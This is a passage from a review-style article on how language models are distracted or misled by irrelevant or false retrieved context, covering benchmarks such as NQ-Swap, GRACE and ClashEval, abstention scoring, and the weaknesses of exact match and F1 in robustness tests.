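Earlier studies of irrelevant text mostly measured how much accuracy fell, without checking for a particular wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. One problem asks how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if an $8 bar lasts two months. The answer is $48, but OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered $96 after the researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months.

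The researchers started from 100 problems that at least one prompting method could solve, and tested about 40 altered versions of each. When asked to reason step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions. It scored 6% on a stricter measure, which counts a problem only if the model solves every altered version of it. As with AddSent's worst of five sentences, the stricter measure gives the model many chances to fail.

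Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy on the altered versions from 72.4% to 77.8%, but lowered it on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 58.8%. The drop may have been small because Shi and colleagues' instruction didn't ask the model to abstain. Irrelevant sentences also reduced accuracy more when they were on the same topic as the problem. Both models they tested are long out of date.

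Lee and colleagues report similar drops for 2025 reasoning models, measured as the percentage fall in a model's average score over eleven datasets. An irrelevant document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 9.0%, and an irrelevant chat history by 19.6%. The "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract needs more caution because it is for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with distractors written for each question, and because the average is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. On one customer-service task, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores would fall by 45%.

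### Measuring distraction by whether a model abstains

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score each irrelevant passage separately. They tell a model to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

If a passage has a score of 0.9, the model has only a 10% chance of abstaining. The score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer, so it doesn't show what the answer would have been. A model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory also produces a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

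To check whether the score predicts errors, the researchers put a distracting passage next to the gold passage and tested seven models on Natural Questions. Passages with scores below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while those with scores above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, lost 5.9 points with the more distracting passages.

Among the passages written by a language model, those on a related topic distracted least. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth date, one such passage gave his son's, which is the kind of mismatch MisleadQA tests. The weak effect is consistent with MisleadQA's instruction test, since these models were also allowed to abstain. The model-written passages that distracted most, on average, mentioned a wrong answer along with a disclaimer. For a question about which film features "On the Road Again", one passage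 described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. A small model, Falcon-3-3B, answered with that film, although the gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*.

Real search results distracted the models more than most of the written passages. Irrelevant results near the top were more distracting than those further down, and adding a second ranking step to improve the search made the top ones even more distracting.

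The seven models largely agreed about which passages were distracting. In the test by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, by contrast, made-up words affected different questions in different models. Meaningful distractors probably transfer better between models than gibberish does, as AddSent's sentences transferred better than AddAny's word strings.

### When the text doesn't reveal the mismatch

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested true hints that omit the detail the reader needs. One of its 1,000 questions about Iran asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint states that he married a German student in 1931, but not that this was his second marriage.

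For nine models answering in English, the hint lowered average accuracy from 48.3% to 22.8% and raised the share of answers that matched it from 22.7% to 67.1%. GPT-4o chose the hinted answer least often, at 41.6%, and DeepSeek-V3 most often, at 77.4%.

The 67.1% is not comparable with MisleadQA's lure rate of 29.3% because it covers all questions, including the many that the models couldn't answer without help, and the models had no option to abstain. The prompt also introduced the hint as "a piece of information", which suggests that it is relevant. A model has no basis for rejecting the hint if it hasn't learned that Jamalzadeh married twice.

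Shafiei and colleagues also gave the models a correct explanation together with the hint. Average accuracy in English was 82.5%, compared with 96.8% for the explanation alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were right about 98% of the time with or without the hint, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92.9% to 57.3%. In MisleadQA, the same Llama model almost never chose the lure when it had both the gold and the out-of-scope passage. The results probably differ because MisleadQA counted only questions the model could already answer, and because its passages stated their dates, places and names. The correct passage may therefore protect small models less well in ordinary use than it did in MisleadQA.

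### Larger models that search the web

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best with web search, answering 70.1% correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.3%.

Hu and colleagues looked for the cause of the top two models' errors by running each model again. They first gave it only the pages that contained the answer. If it succeeded, they added the other pages from its search and counted a failure as distraction. Distraction was the main cause of error, ahead of failures to find the right pages. They contrast this with earlier reports that reasoning models do about as well with noisy passages as with clean ones.

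This suggests that true but inapplicable text can still mislead large models, though it doesn't show how often. The other pages could be outdated, out of scope or unreliable, and the main results don't separate the three kinds. Judging from the scores, the set had only 144 questions, some of which came from a dataset whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed it. A model whose answers vary from one run to the next could also fail the second test by chance.

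Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks of outdated information, nearly all of the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by always trusting the newest one. That rule would fail on MisleadQA's Nebraska question, where the out-of-scope passage has the later date. For their own controlled benchmark, Hu and colleagues looked for newer pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world.

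## Which answer should count as correct when the context is false?

The correct answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the passage says or what is true. Some benchmarks count the passage's answer as correct and others count the real-world answer, so the same reply can be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

Take the edited passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. For Longpre and colleagues, the gold answer to the question of who the US fought in World War 1 is now "Taiwan". Tests of misinformation such as ClashEval and MisleadQA keep the real-world answer, which would be "Germany". Exact match then gives these results:

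| Reply | EM, gold answer "Taiwan" | EM, gold answer "Germany" |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 |
| The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany | 0 | 0 |

No reply can match both gold answers, so a model that scores 80% under one rule can score at most 20% under the other. The third reply is arguably the most useful, but it is wrong under both rules.

### One dataset scored both ways

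NQ-Swap is a set of Natural Questions passages with substituted answers. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, score it both ways. In their "strict" mode, the prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, and the substitute counts as correct. In their "truth" mode, the prompt warns that the passage may be misleading, and the original answer counts as correct. The questions and passages are the same in both modes. The scores were:

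| Model | Original answer, no passage | Original answer, truth mode | Substitute, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.5% | 42.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 17.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 60.0% | 35.5% | 63.0% |

A score on NQ-Swap therefore means little unless the paper says which answer it counted. (The paper gives the size of each dataset as 500 questions, but 91.5% of 500 isn't a whole number. The NQ-Swap scores fit a set of 200.)

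The models made many mistakes in both modes. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% after reading a false passage, despite the warning.

Jin and colleagues' method combines the model's usual predictions with predictions from the passage alone and from memory alone. It starts with a 90% weight on trusting the passage in strict mode and 30% in truth mode. The method raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 63.0% to 81.0% in strict mode and from 42.0% to 77.0% in truth mode. On ordinary datasets with accurate passages, it lowered truth-mode scores by 0.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the model and dataset.

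### The case for following the passage

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) argues most firmly that relevant context should always take priority over what a model learned in training, mainly because the world changes. A model trained two years ago may name the wrong president, and a doctor may ask about a treatment that didn't exist when training ended. Such a model is given a passage to correct what it learned.

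On this view, "Taiwan" stands in for a new fact. Researchers can't easily collect thousands of facts that changed after a model's training, so they invent changes. A model that rejects every passage contradicting its memory would also reject real updates.

Longpre and colleagues add that people expect a model's answers to agree with the text it retrieved. If the model always follows that text, users can trace an error to its source, which they can't do if some answers come from the model's memory and aren't marked as such.

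The case for accepting the answer given in the context is even stronger for private documents and fiction. An employee who asks how many days of leave a contract allows wants the number in that contract, even if most contracts give a different one. In a novel where the US fights Taiwan in 1917, "Taiwan" is the correct answer to the question of whom the US fought that year.

The weak point is the choice of facts. A sensible reader would accept a new president more readily than a new enemy in World War 1, because only the president can still change. A test that rewards following the passage in both cases penalises that judgement.

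### The case for resisting it

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) opens with the example of Google's AI-written search summaries, which in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Both answers were faithful to web pages the system had retrieved, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. If the correct answer is always the one given in the passage, both were correct.

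People who type a question into a search engine usually want to know about the world. They didn't choose the passages and may never read them, so they can't easily catch an error. The problem isn't rare. Pham Van and Tran cite an estimate that 57% of web queries bring up paragraphs that contradict each other.

But a model's memory can also be wrong, so ignoring the passage helps only if the model has a better answer. Without any context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 43.4% of Pham Van and Tran's own questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly.

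### When the task settles the question

Much of the dispute disappears if the prompt says what the user wants. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same conflicting passages in five tasks with different correct answers:

| Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's |
| Answer from the passage only | The passage's |
| Answer from your own knowledge only | The model's earlier answer |
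| Use both the passage and your own knowledge | Both, with an explanation of the conflict |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both, with an explanation of the conflict |

For each model, the researchers kept only claims that it endorsed consistently under several wordings of the prompt. They then found or wrote passages that contradicted those claims. For example, if a model endorses the claim that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the planet's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that an alien dance party did.

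The conflict hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores on the other tasks. When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. So GPT-5.2 sometimes followed passages it was told to ignore and failed to follow passages it was told to use.

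Adding an explanation to the plausible contradictions made models rely on them more. This improved results when the passage's answer counted as correct and worsened them when the model's own answer did, so a method that helps on one task can hurt on another.

The questions came from datasets in which real sources support two or more answers, and Sun and colleagues counted as correct whichever one the model already believed. The 33.7% therefore does not measure accuracy about the world.

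Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated a false answer from the context. The context was one false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. With no instruction, GPT-5.5 gave it 98.4% of the time and Claude 99.1%. Many of the questions were obscure, so the models may often have been unable to answer them correctly without the context.

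A benchmark can therefore justify either gold answer by stating the task in its prompt. Choosing the gold answer is harder when the prompt is an ordinary question with search results attached and no instruction about which source to trust.

### Giving both answers

In that case, a system could report what the passage says and what the model remembers. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to do this. They turned each training question into up to four examples, as with the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania:

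| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| "Ukraine" replaced with "Brazil" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| About something else | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

When a passage has been edited, the researchers score the model's first answer against the substitute answer and its second against the original, so they don't have to choose only one as correct.

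When answering from the passage, the 11-billion-parameter model gave the substitute answer for 84.9% of edited passages, compared with 66.8% for a version trained only on the original passages. On original passages, its accuracy was 78.1%, about a point lower than that version's. It also recognised 99.5% of the random passages as unhelpful.

The answers from memory were much less accurate. Only 31.1% were correct when the passage was empty, and only 7.4% on questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the training set. The passage also affected these answers. Accuracy rose to 44.7% with edited passages, probably because the rest of the passage still contained hints. In other cases, the false text affected both answers. After the researchers replaced Sigmund Freud's name with Robert Remak's, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers when asked who founded psychoanalysis.

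A current model remembers far more than T5 did, so the second answer should now be more useful. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) also describes an argument for showing users both answers and letting them decide. This suits users who can check a source, but it's less helpful to those who asked because they didn't know the answer. A system can also abstain when its evidence conflicts, an option that *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) traces to Chen, Zhang and Choi's work on models that read many passages.

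*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) bases the expected response on why the sources disagree. If a source is outdated or false, the model should give the correct answer, but if the sources express different opinions, it should present them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as expected in 74.2% of cases with outdated or false sources but only 36.2% of cases with conflicting opinions. When the prompt named the type of conflict, these figures rose to 80.3% and 87.9%.

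### Rewarding abstention

Suppose the user does want the true answer, and the system must either give one or decline. Pham Van and Tran score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

This is positive only when *q* is above 0.5, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer if it is more likely right than wrong, and to abstain otherwise. The score for a whole test is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

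Plain accuracy can hide large differences that this score reveals. Pham Van and Tran looked at 267 questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory but for which the context was false. They compared an ordinary prompt with context-aware decoding (CAD), which exaggerates the context's effect on each predicted word, and AdaCAD, which exaggerates it more when the predictions with and without the context differ more:

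| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% | −7.9 |
| CAD | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% | −36.7 |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% | −57.0 |

(The last column follows from the others.)

AdaCAD is slightly more accurate than the other two, but it is also wrong more than three times as often as the ordinary prompt, because it answers falsely where the ordinary prompt abstains.

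AdaCAD's rule has a basic flaw, because a large difference between the two predictions shows that the context and the model disagree, but not which of them is right. With false contexts, the average strength of AdaCAD's adjustment was nearly the same for questions the model answered correctly from memory (0.345) and questions it got wrong (0.343). Yet with accurate context, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method tested on Llama.

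### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

Let *p* be the share of contexts that are right, among those that give an answer. Let *S*(1) be a method's average score when the context is right and *S*(0) its average score when the context is wrong. If the method works the same way whatever *p* is, its overall score is

*S* = *p* × *S*(1) + (1 − *p*) × *S*(0)

Plotted against *p*, this is a straight line from *S*(0) on the left to *S*(1) on the right.

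Suppose a trusting method scores 70 with right contexts and −60 with wrong ones, while a cautious method scores 40 and −8. Their overall scores are 130*p* − 60 and 48*p* − 8. These are equal when 82*p* = 52, or *p* ≈ 0.63:

| Share of right contexts | Trusting method | Cautious method | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −27.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
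| 0.90 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 57.0 |

Someone who knows *p* can choose the better method each time, so their score follows the cautious line up to 0.63 and then the steeper trusting line. With more methods, the best attainable score follows the highest line at every point. This curve is convex, meaning its slope never decreases from left to right.

This result is mathematically modest. It doesn't show how much a system would gain from knowing *p*, and a method that could always recognise false contexts would be best at every *p*. Experiments are needed to determine whether existing methods come close to that.

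### GRACE: one question, four contexts

Pham Van and Tran's GRACE benchmark uses lists of facts from Wikidata as context instead of prose. Each question comes with four versions of the context: one with the right answer, one with a necessary fact removed, one with a false answer in place of the right one, and one with both answers. The question and the model's memory stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the context.

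They tested thirteen existing methods, nine of them on both Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B and four on Llama alone. These are some of the correct-minus-wrong scores with Qwen, on 675 questions:

| Method | Right answer | Fact missing | False answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| FaithfulRAG (follows the context) | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
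| USC (compares several sampled answers) | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Astute RAG (starts from memory) | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead (ignores the context) | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

No existing method did well both when the context contained the right answer and when it contained a false one. The ordinary prompt is close to the trusting method in the example above, and Astute RAG is close to the cautious one.

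Pham Van and Tran's system first prompts the model six times to write down what it learned in training about the facts in the context, because learned facts tend to vary less across the notes than guesses do. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then answers both from the context and from what it learned in training, much as in DisentQA, and a trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

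The selector adjusts the probability of any answer that comes from the context according to *p*. It learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, so the adjustment is

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(*p*) − logit(0.25)

where logit(*x*) is log[*x* / (1 − *x*)]. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.9 if three quarters of the contexts are right and falls to 0.25 if only a tenth are. The system answers if its best candidate is above 0.5.

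Pham Van and Tran tested their system on mixtures of right and false contexts and gave it the true value of *p*. It beat the best existing method by 25.8 points at *p* = 0.25 and 21.3 points at *p* = 0.5, but the difference at *p* = 0.99 was within the margin of error. They picked the best existing method separately for each mixture after seeing the scores, which favours the older methods. However, only the new system was given *p*, and they had developed it on this benchmark.

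GRACE also provides some evidence for giving both answers. When the context was false, the ordinary prompt produced a wrong answer with no warning 69.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the new system. But the new system also raised a false alarm in 12.7% of cases where the context was right. Pham Van and Tran did not test whether people would notice the warnings or act on them.

Some false contexts in GRACE are easy to spot. One list of facts about the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti included George Washington among his children, and Washington was the false answer for 101 of the 675 questions. Removing those questions hardly changed the overall results.

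### What the theory assumes

The straight lines depend on the assumption that deployments differ only in *p*, meaning that right contexts are equally helpful everywhere and false ones equally misleading. GRACE meets this condition because Pham Van and Tran mix versions of the same questions. Real systems may not meet it, because a website that attracts more false text might also attract more convincing false text, which would change both *p* and *S*(0).

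The assumption failed on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain altered answers. With Llama, the selector gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right. The system scored −29.1, well below GenRead's −9.5. GenRead did better by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG and beat the other ten methods.

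The model's memory also has to be accurate enough to be useful. On a set of housing-law questions that Qwen got wrong 60% of the time without context, the new system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

Someone must also know *p* or have a reasonable estimate of it. An operator could check a sample of retrieved passages, but the share of false ones may differ between topics and change over time.

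With scores of +1 and −1, a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, the system should answer only when *q* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). For a medical question where an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, that threshold is 0.9.

Finally, the theory assumes that the real-world answer is the target, so it can't be used to decide whether that is the right target. It is also compatible with counting the context's answer as correct. If the user asks what a contract or a novel says, the text is right by definition, so *p* is 1 and following the context is the best policy.

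### Separate scores for the two kinds of conflict

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the two kinds of conflict separately in *Trust or Abstain?*, so they don't have to choose a value of *p*. They have each model answer every question once from memory and once with the passage. A method's context faithfulness is its accuracy on questions where only the answer with the passage was right, and its knowledge faithfulness is its accuracy on questions where only the answer from memory was right.

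The term "faithfulness" is easy to misread because papers define it differently. In *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), as in much of the work on "context-faithful" models, it means following the passage even when the passage is counterfactual. Zhu and colleagues' measure of context faithfulness, however, never gives credit for a false answer.

These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CONFLICTBANK:

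| Method | Accuracy, all questions | Context faithfulness | Knowledge faithfulness | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer from memory | 23.5 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| Always use the passage | 69.4 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 50.9 |
| TPC (compares the model's confidence in each answer) | 69.6 | 92.3 | 36.4 | 64.3 |
| Context-Eval (asks the model to judge the passage) | 58.9 | 61.6 | 90.3 | 76.0 |
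| SABER (Zhu and colleagues' method) | 80.2 | 97.0 | 88.1 | 92.5 |

Always using the passage gives a respectable 69.4% accuracy because the passage was right far more often than the model's memory. But it loses nearly every correct answer that the model had and the passage lacked. The average of the two faithfulness scores reveals this weakness, because a method that relies on only one source can't score much above 50.

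SABER trains two small networks to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether each answer is right. It did best here, but the networks were trained on examples from the same collection of datasets, and all four models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The average still contains a choice, because it treats both kinds of conflict as equally common. If the passage is right in a share *r* of the conflicts, accuracy on them is

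*r* × context faithfulness + (1 − *r*) × knowledge faithfulness

Under the same assumption as before, accuracy again changes linearly with the share of conflicts in which the passage is right. Context-Eval has a higher average than TPC, but TPC is more accurate when the passage is right in more than about 64% of conflicts. Readers can calculate this threshold only if a paper reports both scores.

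## What do exact match and F1 miss when the context is false?

Exact match and F1 don't show why an answer is wrong. They compare each reply only with the gold answer, so an answer based on the false context, an abstention and an unrelated mistake can all score 0. F1 also gives partial credit to some answers based on the false context, and many correct answers get low scores on both metrics because their wording differs from the gold answer. As a result, a system can look more or less robust than it is.

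Unless stated otherwise, the gold answer in the examples below is the real-world one.

### Correct answers in different words

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how many correct answers word matching rejects. They took 301 questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions and collected 1,490 different answers from twelve systems. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system it came from, using a search engine where necessary, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements. Some of the results were:

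| System | EM | F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, with 64 example answers | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, answered from memory, and the other systems searched Wikipedia. Across all twelve systems, judged accuracy averaged about 24 points higher than exact match (EM). The gap was smallest for DPR, which copies its answers from the text, and largest for InstructGPT.

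The ranking of the models also changed. The two versions of InstructGPT ranked in the last two places by EM, but the judges ranked the version with examples first. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 between the judges' ranking and EM's, and 0.37 between the judges' and F1's.

The judges accepted 493 answers that EM had scored as wrong. About half of these meant the same as a gold answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% or so involved ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers.

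EM rarely accepts a wrong answer. *CLEV* (2025), a study of grading by votes among language models, found that EM wrongly accepted at most 0.7% of answers and wrongly rejected between 17.0% and 34.7%, depending on the model and dataset.

The problem is smaller when systems copy from a paragraph. Bulian and colleagues showed raters a SQuAD question, its paragraph, the gold answer and a system's answer, and asked whether the system's answer was at least as good. They collected 23,260 ratings. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that were not exact matches, but F1 was still close to the human verdict for whole systems:

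| System | EM | F1, one gold answer | F1, all gold answers | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

If EM rejects the same share of correct answers with and without the false passage, the effect on a robustness test is limited. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with clean context and 60 with a false passage, and EM accepts 70% of the correct answers in both cases. EM then falls from 56 to 42, a drop of 14 points instead of 20, but the relative drop is still 25%. If EM accepts only half of the correct answers given with the false passage, it falls from 56 to 30, and the relative drop appears to be 46%.

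A test that counts the substituted answer as correct may have several gold answers for the original passage but only one for the edited passage. The model's score could then fall even if it read both passages perfectly. In Bulian and colleagues' table, using one gold answer instead of all of them lowers F1 by about 7.5 points for every system. The effect is probably smaller for names than for the longer phrases found in SQuAD.

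Longpre and colleagues checked this more directly with alias substitution, which only swaps one correct name for another. T5 still gave an answer matching neither name on at least 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The researchers read 40 of these answers and found that 16 (40%) referred to the original answer in other words. So of every 15 points apparently lost to the change of name, about 6 were correct answers that exact match marked wrong.

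### Misled answers that earn partial credit

A false answer can earn partial F1 credit for the words it shares with the true one. Suppose the question is when the United States declared war on Germany, the gold answer is "April 6, 1917", and the false passage says 1918. A model that replies "April 6, 1918" shares two of its three words with the gold answer, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. An abstention such as "I don't know" scores 0.

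If every answer were a day, month and year, and the false passages changed only the year, F1 would miss most of the harm. If a model got all 100 dates right without the false passages, but with them got 60 right and repeated the false year in the other 40, its EM would fall 40 points to 60, while its mean F1 would fall only 13 points to 87.

A shared unit also earns a wrong answer partial credit. ClashEval changed the maximum dose of olanzapine on a page from 30 mg to 45 mg, and "45 mg" has an F1 of 0.5 against "30 mg", while "Taiwan" scores 0 against "Germany". A model could therefore seem to resist false dates and doses better than false names just because false dates and doses share more words with the correct answers.

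Exact match avoids this problem, except with some decimal numbers. The usual normalisation removes punctuation, including decimal points, so "3.0 mg" becomes "30 mg" and counts as an exact match for a dose ten times as large. ClashEval multiplied some numbers by 0.1, so a similar test could produce this error.

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a web-searching system in which the dates "2 June 1943" and "June 3, 1943" have an F1 of 0.67, although they are different days. Many such systems use F1 as the reward in training, so a wrong date like this gets a higher reward than not answering. Wan and colleagues got better results when a language model graded the training answers, though another model from the same family graded the final test.

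Bulian and colleagues found that a higher F1 didn't reliably mean a better answer. Among answers that shared some words with the gold answer, the proportion that were acceptable was similar at most levels of F1, so an F1 of 0.6 doesn't mean "twice as correct" as 0.3. One system's answer, "P is not equal to NP", scored above 0.8 against the gold answer "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim about the difficulty of computing problems. For a question about what was typical of Southern California's weather, the answer "rain" scored 0.67 against "infrequent rain".

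### Word order and lists

False context makes a reply more likely to mention two answers, because the model may try to correct the passage or report both. F1 ignores word order, so a reply can get the same score whichever answer it endorses. The table below shows the scores for some replies to the question of who the US fought in World War 1, with "Germany" as the gold answer. The last column shows whether the reply contains the gold answer, which is a common alternative to exact match.

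| Reply | EM | F1 | Contains "Germany" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Germany, not Taiwan | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Taiwan, not Germany | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Germany, Taiwan | 0 | 0.67 | yes |
| The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | no |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | no |

The replies "Germany, not Taiwan" and "Taiwan, not Germany" get the same F1 score, even though they make opposite claims. The reply that explains the conflict scores lower than whichever of them gives the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

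F1 also rewards listing both the true and the false answer. If the two answers have the same number of words, *n*, and share none of them, a list of both has 2*n* words, of which *n* are right. Its F1 is 2*n* / (2*n* + *n*), or 0.67, whichever answer is true. Choosing one answer has an expected F1 equal to the probability that it is right, so listing both scores better on average unless that probability is above 0.67. A list of both scores 0 on exact match and 1 on containment.

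### Different failures with the same score

Suppose one system answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers based on the false context to the other 50, while another answers 50 correctly and abstains on the rest. Both have an EM of 50. If the questions are about drug doses, the first system is much more dangerous.

In Pham Van and Tran's comparison of decoding methods, AdaCAD and the ordinary prompt were about equally accurate when the context was false, but AdaCAD was wrong more than three times as often.

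Accuracy can also fall because a system followed its instructions. Wang and colleagues instructed models to abstain if no passage applied to the question, and plain accuracy counts those abstentions as failures.

A separate abstention score helps only if it has a clear rule for partial refusals. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compares several versions of a system on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. Version F refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones in each run. Version C never clearly refused, but on seven to nine of the unanswerable questions it replied that the information was missing and then offered something related. A two-way score that counts those replies as refusals puts C close to F on the unanswerable questions, while one that counts them as answers gives C no credit for recognizing that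 the information was missing.

The choice of questions also affected the comparison. On the answerable questions, version C scored 0.14 points higher than version F on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference larger than the margin of error. Including the ten unanswerable questions reduced the lead to 0.06, which was within the margin of error.

### Changes in the style of the answer

A false passage can change the wording of a model's answer as well as its content. Suppose a model replies "Germany" without a passage and "According to the passage, the US fought Germany" when given one. Both replies are correct, but EM falls from 1 to 0 and F1 from 1 to 0.29.

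Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with clean context, always in a word or two. With false context, it answers 60 correctly, but 20 of those answers are full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong. Its exact match score falls from 80 to 40, and half of that drop comes from phrasing.

The two InstructGPT results in Kamalloo and colleagues' table suggest how large this effect can be. Both came from the same model, but one prompt included examples of short answers. EM differed by 21.3 points and judged accuracy by only 4.4, so about 17 of the 21 points reflected style. These prompts differed much more than two passages in the same prompt would, so the effect in a robustness test should usually be smaller. It could also raise EM, because a model that writes long answers from memory might copy a short phrase when given a passage, even if the passage added no information.

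Exact match misses more answers from some models than from others. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested whether language models correct a wrong answer after the user states the right one. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually repeated the user's words exactly (in 70% to 91% of the corrected answers), while Mistral-7B put them into a longer sentence. Exact match would have missed many of Mistral's corrections and, with a false suggestion, many of the cases where Mistral was misled.

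The prompt can cause format errors too. Pham Van and Tran's prompts asked for the name of an entity, so models answered "Switzerland" to the question "Does absinthe come from Switzerland?" The researchers left yes-or-no questions out of that comparison.

### Counting any reply that contains the gold answer

The usual fix is containment, which counts a reply as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. Containment accepts replies like "According to the passage, the US fought Germany". It still rejects answers that use a different name for the same thing, and in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample only 10% of the wrongly rejected answers were explanations that contained the gold answer word for word. It also works less well in languages where names change their endings. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes a correct Russian reply that failed the test because the answer had a different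 grammatical form.

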